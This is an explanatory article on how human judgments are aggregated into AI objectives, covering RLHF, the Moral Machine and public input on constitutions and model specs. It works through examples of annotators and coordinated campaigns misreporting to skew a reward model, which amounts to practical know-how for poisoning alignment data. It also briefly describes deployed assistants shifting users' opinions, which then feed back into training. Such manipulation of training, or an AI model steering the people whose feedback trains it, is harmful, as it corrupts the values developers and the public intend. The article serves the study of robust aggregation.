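# Strategic manipulation and feedback loops when public judgments train an AI's values

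## How public judgments become an AI's objective

An AI system's objective is the standard by which it ranks one action or reply above another. Engineers can write some objectives by hand, such as winning at chess. But they have no formula for whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, or for how a chatbot should answer a question about a contested election. For matters like these, developers often build the objective from people's judgments, which may be answers to moral dilemmas, ratings of a model's replies, or votes on written principles.

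Most such systems follow the same chain:

1. Developers ask people to judge a set of examples.
2. They fit a statistical model to the answers, so that it can predict judgments about examples nobody has seen.
3. They merge the fitted models with an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's reports into one decision or one objective. The product is the *learned criterion*: the standard of a good or fair outcome that the system has inferred from people's judgments.
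4. They deploy a system that acts on the criterion.
5. Later they ask people again and revise it.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups should die. Each session has 13 such choices. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to build a program that can make the choice for the car.

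The program describes each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the victims of each character type, such as pregnant woman, male athlete or dog. The other three are for the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. For each visitor, the researchers estimated 23 weights, one per number. A visitor's score for an outcome is the sum of the 23 numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Because people waver, the model treats choices as partly random. The chance that a visitor prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(score of x − score of z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 84%. The researchers chose the weights that make the visitor's actual answers most probable.

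The researchers combined the 1.3 million models by averaging their weights. To make a decision, the program scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters here, because any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking would count the same outcome among its winners. The theorem applies to the population that the averaged model describes, which is a simplified version of the real one.

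To measure how much the averaging loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the program's choice with the winner of an election among the individual fitted models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. This comparison doesn't test whether the individual models were right about the individuals, and each was fitted to only about 14 answers. In simulations with artificial voters, the method found the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100. The researchers acknowledge that visitors may be hasty or ill-informed, and expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out in the average. That is reasonable for errors that point in different directions, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all point the same way.

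### Ratings of chatbot replies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to give replies that people rate higher. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call it arguably the most common way of aligning AI, or making it behave as people want. Annotators choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives replies numerical scores. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

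The step from choices to numbers usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, sets out in its current form. If r(i) is the reward of reply i, the chance that an annotator prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = exp(b·r(i)) / [exp(b·r(i)) + exp(b·r(j))]

where b measures how reliably annotators pick the better reply. At b = 0 they choose at random, and as b grows they almost never slip. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With b = 1, a lead of one point gives the better reply a 73% chance and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training searches for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable, much as the Moral Machine researchers searched for each visitor's weights.

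Unlike the Moral Machine system, standard RLHF fits a single reward model to everybody's answers at once, so the fitting combines the answers without anyone picking a rule for it. This difference matters a good deal for manipulation. Freedman points to a 2023 proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that pooling annotators in this way still amounts to a Borda count, the voting system in which an option earns more points the higher each voter ranks it.

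The winner of a Borda count can depend on which other options are on the ballot. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with five options. Half the voters rank them x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, x wins. If u and v, which nobody ranked first, are removed, y wins, although no voter has changed their mind. The selection of replies shown to annotators can therefore influence which one the reward model favours.

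### Judgments about fairness between people

A reward model scores replies, but some systems must score outcomes that leave some people better off and others worse off. The criterion such a system learns has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. A *social welfare function* does this with a formula that scores an outcome from how well each person fares. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one policy yields 3 to the first person and 0 to the second, while another yields 1 to each. The first policy is better if the function adds up everyone's welfare, and the second is better if it counts only the welfare of the worse-off person.

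The *power mean* is a family of social welfare functions whose single parameter p sets how much weight the worst-off get. Suppose n people fare u₁, …, uₙ, all positive, and count with weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Then

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

for any p other than 0. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product), which serves as its value at p = 0. As p becomes very negative, M approaches the welfare of the worst-off person. The family also has a claim to be more than a convenience, since a short list of axioms, among them symmetry between people and indifference to the unit of measurement, admits no other functions.

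Suppose policy A gives two people 1 and 9, and policy B gives them 4 and 4. B scores 4 whatever p is. A scores 5 at p = 1, 3 at p = 0, and close to 1 when p is very negative. The two policies tie at p = ½, so a judge who prefers A has revealed a p above ½, and a judge who prefers B has revealed a p below it. Further questions with other numbers narrow the range. A program can thus learn a person's idea of fairness from their choices, without asking them to put it into words.

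Pardeshi and colleagues studied a single policy maker and showed that this kind of learning does not need much data. When the weights are known, the number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. When the program must also learn the weights, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. If a quarter of the answers are reversed at random, the bound on the number of comparisons rises fourfold. This result assumes that errors are random. If a judge skews every answer towards equality, the answers will consistently point to the wrong p, and more data from that judge will make the program more confident in it.

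### Votes on written principles

Annotators who rate replies never see the rule their ratings help produce, but developers have also asked the public about the rules themselves. The best-known exercise builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model grades pairs of replies against a list of written principles and the grades guide training. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up such a list with about 1,000 American adults. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

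Polis found two opinion groups, and the organisers kept only statements that passed a threshold of agreement in both. This excluded the statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, as well as the opposing statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The list also depended a good deal on staff judgment. Moderators removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275. Staff then merged near-duplicates, partly to keep the list close in length to Anthropic's 58 principles, and reworded statements of the form "The AI should not do X" into instructions for choosing between replies.

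The public list and the company's overlapped by roughly half. Anthropic trained one model on each list and found the two models equally capable, and people who talked to them rated them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, a difference Anthropic calls clear but small.

OpenAI used people's rankings of model replies to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate replies to each of between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. A separate model ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism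 of pseudoscience. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they meant.

### Public input at the end of 2026

Leading developers around the world now publish written specifications, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. The public's role is mostly advisory. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change and a broad group of staff across departments approves the final text, while outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and exercises like the 2025 survey. OpenAI issued a new version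 on 29 October, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how the document was reorganised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes, and that it admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

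Anthropic's staff similarly wrote its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from outside reviewers and several Claude models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported when the constitution was released that customers can send feedback if they think a reply departs from it.

Public judgments currently reach a model by two routes. Ratings of replies affect it directly, through the reward model, and no one reviews each rating's effect. Opinions about principles first pass through a committee, which is a barrier to manipulation but also leaves the decisions to the company, with the public only advising. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that collective input could enter at every stage, from deciding whether to build a system to choosing its training data and objectives. They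 observe that a small number of people still make most of the consequential choices.

### How the chain bends

People who know that their answers will shape a system may have a reason to *misreport*, meaning to give an answer they do not believe in order to change the result. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little to gain by misreporting. The stakes were higher when some of the same researchers used the method to help a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide where donated food should go, because the few dozen voters included representatives of organisations that receive the food. Noothigattu and colleagues describe these voters as exceptionally thoughtful, and models fitted to people who answered as many as 100 questions predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. Neither fact shows whether the answers were candid, because a voter can slant answers carefully and consistently.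 If the system averages people's answers, a person whose view lies to one side of the average can pull it closer by exaggerating. A rule for combining answers is *strategyproof* if no single person can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

A *coordinated campaign* is an organised effort to shift a result through many matching reports, from real or invented people, and it can have an effect that one person cannot. The Moral Machine average counts every voter equally, so 130,000 matching accounts added to the original 1.3 million would supply one-eleventh of the final weights. Anthropic's filter is harder to manipulate this way. If all the members of a campaign fell into one opinion group, they could not get a statement accepted without the other group's support, though they could still block one by voting it down. However, Polis forms its groups from the votes themselves,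 so a large enough campaign could change the groups. An open feedback form does not sample its respondents, so only the staff who read the responses could catch a campaign.

Feedback loops can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. *Performativity* occurs when deploying a prediction or criterion changes the data it was learned from. People who consult a chatbot every day may come to share some of its views. If they do, and developers then survey them, their answers partly reflect the chatbot's own influence. Tomašev and colleagues describe users steering their assistants and assistants shifting their users' opinions.

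Developers cannot avoid the problem by asking people only once. Freedman imagines that the founders of AI research had succeeded in 1956 and fixed their system to the values of the time, which would now look repressive and would hold back anyone trying to move past them. She proposes periodically asking people a small set of the original questions again and fitting new weights for each participant, without retraining the most resource-intensive parts of the reward model. She tested this on simulated annotators whose values she had set in advance to resemble those of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The system's choices could not influence these annotators, so the test shows that such a pipeline can follow a change in values, but not what happens when the system has helped cause the change.

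## Theorems on how misreporting shifts averaged and fitted rules

The two policies from the fairness example show how far exaggeration can move an average. Policy X gives two people 1 and 9, and policy Y gives them 4 and 4. X has the higher power mean exactly when the parameter p is above 0.5.

### Exaggerating an idea of fairness

Suppose 100 judges set p together and the developers take the plain average of their answers. Sixty judges think p should be 0 and forty think it should be 0.8. The average is 0.32, so the system picks Y, which the sixty prefer. If the forty report 1.5 instead, the average rises to 0.6 and the system picks X.

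None of the forty judges believes in p = 1.5. Above p = 1, the formula scores unequal shares higher than equal shares with the same total. At 1.5, shares of 1 and 9 score 5.8, while equal shares of 5 score 5. At the forty's honest value, the equal shares win, 5 to 4.6. The forty don't need to report 1.5, because any value above 1.25 is enough to change the choice if they all report it. If only one of them lied, that judge could change the choice by reporting 19.

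The sixty can respond by reporting −0.2, which brings the average back to 0.48, and Y wins again until the forty raise their number. As long as the developers accept any value of p, there is no equilibrium. A ceiling of 1 on reports helps in some cases. Here, it stops the forty from lifting the average above 0.4. But if the sixty had held p = 0.2, honest answers would average 0.44, and the forty could still lift the average to 0.52 under the same ceiling.

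Averaging p is a simplification. The single policy maker studied by Pardeshi and colleagues has no other judges to outweigh, and their method treats wrong answers as noise, not as strategy. Pooling the answers differently would also change the result. Suppose the developers asked all 100 judges a wide range of questions and chose the p that contradicts the fewest answers. The forty's exaggeration would then fail, because moving p up from 0 would contradict sixty more answers for every forty it newly matched. Such a fit behaves like a median, which the next section discusses.

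### A game of averaged preferences

The Moral Machine system averages 23 weights per person where this example averages one number. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied that step as a game between two groups, a majority and a minority that makes up a share α of the population, with α below one half. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector. This is a list of weights, which one can picture as an arrow whose direction shows how much the group cares about each feature of an outcome relative to the others. Each group reports an arrow of length 1, which may or may not be its true one. If the majority reports **a** and the minority reports **d**, the program follows the direction of

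**c** = (1 − α)**a** + α**d**

Each group wants the program to make as many decisions as possible its way. Feffer and colleagues assume that the outcomes being compared vary equally in all directions. The share of decisions on which two arrows disagree is then the angle between them divided by 180°, so groups at right angles disagree on half of all choices. The minority gets its way on a share of these disputed choices equal to the angle between **c** and the majority's true arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' true arrows.

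For example, a 60% majority might care only about saving more lives, so its arrow is (1, 0), while the 40% minority cares only about whether the victims were crossing legally, so its arrow is (0, 1), at right angles to the majority's. If both groups are honest, **c** is (0.6, 0.4). It lies 33.7° from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 33.7/90, or 37.4%, of disputes.

That is a little less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. The formula gives these results for honest groups:

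| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 39.8% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 37.4% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 25.5% | 6.0% |

So a minority loses some of its say under averaging even before anyone lies, and it loses most when it disagrees most.

The majority can do better still by misreporting. Lemma 1 of the paper proves that, whatever the minority reports, the majority has a report that makes **c** point exactly along the majority's true arrow. To find it, the majority takes a point in the direction it wants, subtracts the minority's contribution and divides the result by its own weight, here 0.6. A suitable point always exists because the majority's arrow carries more weight. Against a minority that reports (0, 1), the required report is (0.745, −0.667). Weighted by 0.6, it becomes (0.447, −0.4), and adding the minority's contribution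 of (0, 0.4) leaves (0.447, 0). The minority then wins no disputes. In the car example, people who don't care how the victims were crossing have claimed to favour those who cross illegally almost as strongly as they favour saving more lives.

The minority can also misreport, but it cannot turn **c** away from the majority's report by more than arcsin(α/(1−α)), which is 41.8° for a 40% minority and 14.5° for a 20% minority. It reaches this limit when its report is at right angles to **c**. If the majority stayed honest, the 40% minority could report (−0.667, 0.745) and raise its share of disputes from 37.4% to 46.5%, more than its size would justify. By Lemma 1, however, the majority has a winning reply to every such report.

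Feffer and colleagues also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the angle between the true arrows is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1−α)), which is 138.2° for a 40% minority. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of reports that neither side wants to change given what the other reports. The groups in the example are well inside the limit, and their equilibrium is the pair of reports (0.745, −0.667) and (0, 1). The minority's best report there is its honest one, and it still wins no disputes. The majority wins every dispute in every equilibrium of this game, because in any other outcome it could switch to a better report.

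Past the limit there is no resting point. If the two groups want nearly opposite things and the majority leans away from the minority, the majority's report swings past the point directly opposite the minority's true arrow. The minority then does better by pulling **c** round the other side, so the majority has to lean the other way, and the cycle repeats. The limit falls as the groups become more equal in size, to 106.1° for a 49% minority, so the unstable cases are those with evenly matched and strongly opposed groups. The theorem covers only fixed reports, so it doesn't establish who would win if the groups chose their reports partly at random.

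The game understates what people can do in one respect. Every arrow has length 1, so nobody gains by claiming to care more strongly about everything. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights without rescaling them, and in their model a visitor who answers more consistently gets larger weights. A visitor who always answers consistently, sincerely or not, therefore has more influence on the average.

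Researchers still average arrows of length 1. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) do so in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* to turn stakeholders' answers into an objective for allocating donor hearts. Each participant answers about 40 questions comparing overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list against survival after transplant. The method allows only weights of zero or more, which would rule out a report like (0.745, −0.667). This limits misreporting but does not prevent it. If the majority's true arrow were (0.8, 0.6), it could report (0.997, 0.081) against the same minority and win every dispute, whereas an honest report would let the minority win 39% of them. The optimised policy reaches 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for current US policy, but that score is measured against the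 averaged preferences, so it could not reveal a slanted answer. The researchers suggest that future work could combine preferences in other ways.

### Pooled ratings as a Borda count

Annotators who compare chatbot replies report only which reply they prefer, but fitting one reward model to all their answers still amounts to a Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* by studying hidden context, their term for anything that affects an answer but that the reward model never sees, such as the annotator's identity. Pooling the answers leaves only the share that favoured each reply in any pair.

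Their theorem makes three idealising assumptions: unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Under these conditions, the fitted rewards rank the replies by their Borda counts. A reply's Borda count here is its average chance of beating another reply, which gives the same order as the familiar points system.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that the fitted model gives a higher reward to the reply that won more often in the data. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each reply, averaged over its rivals, must equal the recorded one, because if the prediction were too low, raising that reply's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must rank the replies in the same order as their recorded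 win rates.

Annotators can change the winner of a Borda count by misreporting their rankings. For example, three annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. With two points for first place and one for second, A beats B by 8 to 7. If the two who prefer B instead report B, C, A, putting A below the reply everyone likes least, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

In terms of pairwise ratings, the two annotators have lied only about A against C. A majority still prefers A to B, but A's win rate against C has fallen from 100% to 60%, which lowers its overall win rate from 80% to 60%, below B's 70%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures puts B's reward 0.31 points above A's, so the model predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% of them chose A over B in the data.

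The French Academy of Sciences tried Jean-Charles de Borda's rule and dropped it because it was easy to manipulate. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men". If both sides manipulate, they can get a result neither wants. For example, if three annotators on each side all rank the other side's favourite below C, the three replies tie at 6 points each, even though every annotator thinks C is the worst.

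People may have sympathetic reasons for misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grants need them badly, but a comparison records only which reply someone prefers, not by how much. So the fitted model ranks the grant information low even if including it would be better once everyone's gains and losses are added up. A low-income student who understood the rule could give that information more weight only by rating its closest rivals below replies that are actually worse.

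Real pipelines depart from the idealised conditions, and Halpern and colleagues explain the effects of some of these departures. Annotators compare only a few of the possible replies, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Many developers also reduce the answers on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. That changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A still beats both B and C by three votes to two after the lie, so this manipulation fails. But taking a majority only works if several people have rated the same pair.

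Near-duplicate replies have the opposite effect. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions can affect the result of a Borda-like rule. Suppose the example has a fourth reply, a paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below it. Honest rankings now give A 13 points and B 12. If one of B's two supporters puts A last, B wins 12 to 11. With three replies, one liar could only force a tie, so the paraphrase reduces the number of liars B needs to win outright from two to one.

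### Why the model's use of the scores matters

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that standard pooled RLHF can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict the results above. The difference comes from how the trained model is assumed to use its rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that it chooses the reply with the highest reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it chooses between pairs of options with the probabilities the formula predicts, so it sometimes picks the lower-scored one. They also assume that the pairs in deployment follow the same distribution as those in training, and that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of the features available to the model. On average, such a model affects everyone's welfare exactly as if it had drawn an annotator at random for each question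 and copied that person's answer. If each annotator always gives the same answer to the same question, a false answer can hurt but never help the person who gives it.

In the example with five annotators, the lie raises the rate at which the fitted model picks B over A from 40% to 58%, as the two liars wanted. But the model also now picks C over A 22% of the time and C over B 18% of the time, though it never picked C before. Across the three pairs, the expected number of times B is chosen stays the same, while A's falls by 0.4 and C's rises by 0.4. The two liars prefer A to C, so they end up worse off than if they had been honest.

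Which account fits a real chatbot depends on how strongly its developers optimise for reward. In the standard formula given by Halpern and colleagues, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the model favours high rewards. At β = 10, B's lead of 0.31 points multiplies its odds against A by about 21. A chatbot also writes its own replies and seldom chooses between two fixed ones. The closer training comes to "always give the highest-scoring reply", the more the Borda result applies, and the more someone can gain by lying about C.

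Even in the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, people can gain influence by overstating their preferences. An honest annotator who is torn between two replies will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. An annotator who always chooses the slightly better one has more influence on that question than an honest one would. Consistent visitors have the same advantage in the Moral Machine average.

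### Uniform groups, full knowledge and collusion

Feffer and colleagues say that treating each of their two groups as uniform is a simplification, and argue that the problems would not simply disappear if opinions varied within each group. They don't prove this, and a divided majority does behave differently. Suppose half of the 60% majority leans 60° one way and half leans 60° the other way, along some feature the minority doesn't care about. When everyone is honest, the halves partly cancel and the majority's pull drops from 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than the united minority's 0.4. The combined arrow then lies 53° from the majority's middle view and 37° from the minority's. Under Lemma 1, the majority could still get any single direction it could agree on, but its members no longer want the same one, so "the majority always wins" is best read as a result about cohesive blocs.

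To calculate its report of (0.745, −0.667), the majority had to know the minority's size and what the minority would report. If it believed the minority was 30% of the population when it was really 40%, it would report (0.904, −0.429), and the minority would win 16% of disputes, less than half of what it wins when everyone is honest. If the majority guessed 45%, the minority would again win no disputes, but **c** would point 14.8° past the majority's own arrow, on the side away from the minority's. The program would then decide about 8% of all cases against the wishes of both groups.

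In the Borda case, the two annotators had to know that A was the reply to beat. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined, but they may still not know how other people will answer. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a manipulator needs to know about the other votes. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting methods, in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks never saw the other ballots, only partial information of the kind a poll might supply, such as which candidates had the most first-place votes or who would win if everyone voted sincerely.

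With this much information, the networks learned to manipulate Borda elections very profitably. They did poorly against Instant Runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. A voter who knew every ballot could manipulate that method quite profitably too. So Borda's weakness doesn't depend on full knowledge. But the simulated voters had some reliable information about the others, and a paid annotator who sees one pair of replies at a time may have none. The usual reason for assuming full knowledge, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* also gives, is caution, because designers can't know what a future manipulator will find out.

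The last assumption is that a group acts as one player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that its members needn't collude if each knows the direction of the combined arrow and the relative sizes of the groups. They argue that if uncoordinated members produced a different result from a coordinated group, at least one group would be doing worse than it could. Since its members all want the same thing, some member would be failing to maximise their own benefit, which contradicts the assumption that members are rational.

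The argument has a gap, because people with identical goals can each do the best they can, given what the others are doing, and still end up with a poor joint result. For example, drivers who would all prefer to keep to the other side of the road cannot get there by switching one at a time. In this game such results look unlikely, because any member can move the combined arrow a little in the right direction without help. The difficulty is that each member can move it so little. In a population of 1,000 with a 40% minority at right angles, where everyone else is honest, one majority member who misreports as effectively as possible changes the outcome of about one dispute in 2,500. Among the 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors it would be about one in three million, so even a little effort spent working out the lie would outweigh the gain. Holliday and colleagues make the same point about elections,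 where one voter among thousands almost never changes the result.

If the rule limits how extreme a single report can be, as the game does by fixing every arrow's length, a large sample therefore protects against one person who exaggerates. The judge who reported p = 19 faced no such limit. Some training methods also lack one. In an example from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a single annotator badly distorts a model by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

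A large number of participants gives much less protection against people who act together, since their effects add up. For Borda elections, *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) proves that finding the best joint lie is NP-hard even for two manipulators, so no known method solves it quickly in every case when there are many candidates. This is a weak barrier in practice. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) found that the rule offers little defence against coalitions. The difficulty also arises only with many candidates, whereas the four replies per prompt in OpenAI's 2025 survey can be ranked in only 24 ways.

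## Theorems on rules that resist misreporting and what they cost

Averages and Borda counts both give people reasons to misreport, and changing the voting rule does not generally remove the problem. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that always name a single winner. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

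The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, because a voter can lie only by voting for the option they like less, which cannot help them. With three options, a voter can also lie about how they rank the options below their favourite, as the two annotators did in the Borda example when they put A last.

In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that pick the winner by lottery. Any strategyproof lottery must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ranking or always chooses between the same two options. If the rule must also choose any option that everybody ranks first, the only possibility is a *random dictatorship*, which draws one voter by lot and follows that voter's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a report matters only if the voter who made it is drawn, and the rule then follows it exactly.

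A random dictatorship also gives a 40% minority its way 40% of the time, which is more than it would get from averaging. Feffer and colleagues count this in its favour but also list objections. Gibbard himself found such rules unattractive because they leave too much to chance. Others have doubted that one person's preferences should settle a major question, or that people would accept a random stranger's choice as fair.

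### The median

Hervé Moulin avoided the theorem in 1980 by limiting which preferences people can have. Suppose the options lie on a line, and each person has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call these preferences *single-peaked*. Choosing the median, the middle report when all are put in order, is then strategyproof. Someone whose favourite is below the median can only leave the median unchanged or raise it by reporting a point above it, and neither helps.

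Groups can't gain by misreporting to a median rule either. To pull the median down, at least one person whose favourite is at or above it must report a lower number, and that person ends up worse off. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, point out that an even number of reports needs care. If two people favour 0 and 1 and the developers use the midpoint of their reports, the first person can report −1 and get exactly 0. Moulin's remedy was to add a fictitious voter with a fixed report, so that there is always a middle report.

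In the previous section's example, sixty of the 100 judges are at p = 0 and forty are at p = 0.8, and the unequal policy X wins only if the combined value of p is above 0.5. The forty could make X win under the average by exaggerating, but the median stays at 0 whether they report 1.5 or 19.

But suppose the forty invent 21 extra respondents who all report 0.8. There are now 61 reports of 0.8 and 60 of 0, so the median rises to 0.8 and the system picks X. Averaging would have been easier to manipulate, since a single invented judge reporting 19 raises the average to 0.505. Under the median, a campaign must invent one more respondent than the number by which it is outnumbered. This is a real improvement over averaging when opinion is lopsided, but a small one when it is close. If 100 judges split 51 to 49, three invented respondents would be enough.

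### Medians of several weights

Most learned criteria involve more than one number. The Moral Machine program has 23 weights per person, and lists of weights have no natural order, so there is no obvious middle one. Researchers have extended the median to such lists in two ways. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each weight separately. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports.

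If people want the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal list of weights, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof. With two weights and an odd number of people, it is also close to being the only choice. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) draw on an earlier theorem for this case in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions*. The theorem shows that a strategyproof rule must be a coordinate-wise median for some choice of axes if it treats people alike and never picks a point when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse.

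The coordinate-wise median can be judged by the total distance from its result to everyone's ideal. Suppose three people's ideals for two weights are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), at a total distance of 5, while the best point is (0, 1), at 4.47. The ratio of 1.12 is the worst possible with three people. With any odd number n of people, the worst ratio is √2·√(n² + 1)/(n + 1), which approaches 1.41 as n grows. No other strategyproof rule that treats people alike and doesn't use randomness has a lower worst ratio. The guarantee weakens with more than two weights. The best general limit cited is the square root of the number of weights, which is 4.8 for the Moral Machine's 23.

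The geometric median minimizes the total distance to the reported points, but it isn't strategyproof. Each person in effect pulls the result towards their reported point with the same force, however far away it is. Moving a report further out in the same direction therefore changes nothing, but changing the direction can help. In the simplest example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one of three voters brings the result about 13% closer to their ideal by reporting a different point. They also prove that the possible gain has no general upper bound.

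A voter gains most from misreporting when other people's reports lie almost along a single line, as they would in a population polarised over one question. The voter then does best to report a point nearer that line, playing down their views on everything else. If everybody did this, the reports would be more polarised than people's actual views, and the incentive to misreport would grow.

If the other reports come independently from a smooth distribution over at least five weights, then with enough voters the gain from misreporting almost certainly stays below a factor that depends only on that distribution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that a voter can gain a lot by lying only if their true ideal lies in a very precise place, so strong incentives to lie should be rare in practice. A colluding minority can still shift the geometric median, but cannot move it arbitrarily far, as one person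 can with an average.

The coordinate-wise median no longer resists misreporting by groups once there is a second weight, because people can trade votes. Suppose five people have the ideals (10, −1), (−1, 10), (0, 0), (4, −5) and (−5, 4). Both medians are 0. The first person cares mostly about raising the first weight, and the second person about raising the second. If they both report (10, 10), both medians rise to 4, and the distance between the result and each of their ideals falls from 10.0 to 7.8.

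Both kinds of median also disadvantage minorities. When the population consists of two groups and everyone within a group gives the same report, the median is the majority's report. Feffer and colleagues note that under the coordinate-wise median the majority therefore wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The majority has no reason to lie because honest reporting already gives it everything it could have gained by lying.

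### Learning rewards from strategic labellers

The results about medians assume that people care how close the learned weights are to their own. But someone who rates chatbot replies cares about what the chatbot does. Kleine Buening and colleagues model labellers this way in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their setup, each labeller compares pairs of options, and the system estimates each labeller's weights and derives a policy from them.

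The basic example has two labellers and two options, each described by two features. Option A scores (½, ½) and option B scores (¾, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second, so their true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A is worth ½ to each labeller, a total of 1, while B is worth ¾ to labeller 1 and nothing to labeller 2. A system that maximises the total therefore picks A.

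If labeller 1 instead answers as though their weights were (1, −1), the reported weights add up to (1, 0), and B wins by ¾ to ½. Labeller 1's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, labeller 2's falls from ½ to 0, and the total falls from 1 to ¾. Labeller 1 gains by pretending to dislike what labeller 2 wants, just as the majority did in the averaging game.

Maximising the benefit of the worst-off labeller does not prevent this. Suppose labeller 2's weights are (½, ½). Honest answers again lead to A, which gives both labellers ½, while B would give labeller 2 only ⅜. If labeller 1 instead reports (1, −1), A appears worth nothing to them, so the system treats them as the worst-off labeller under A and switches to B.

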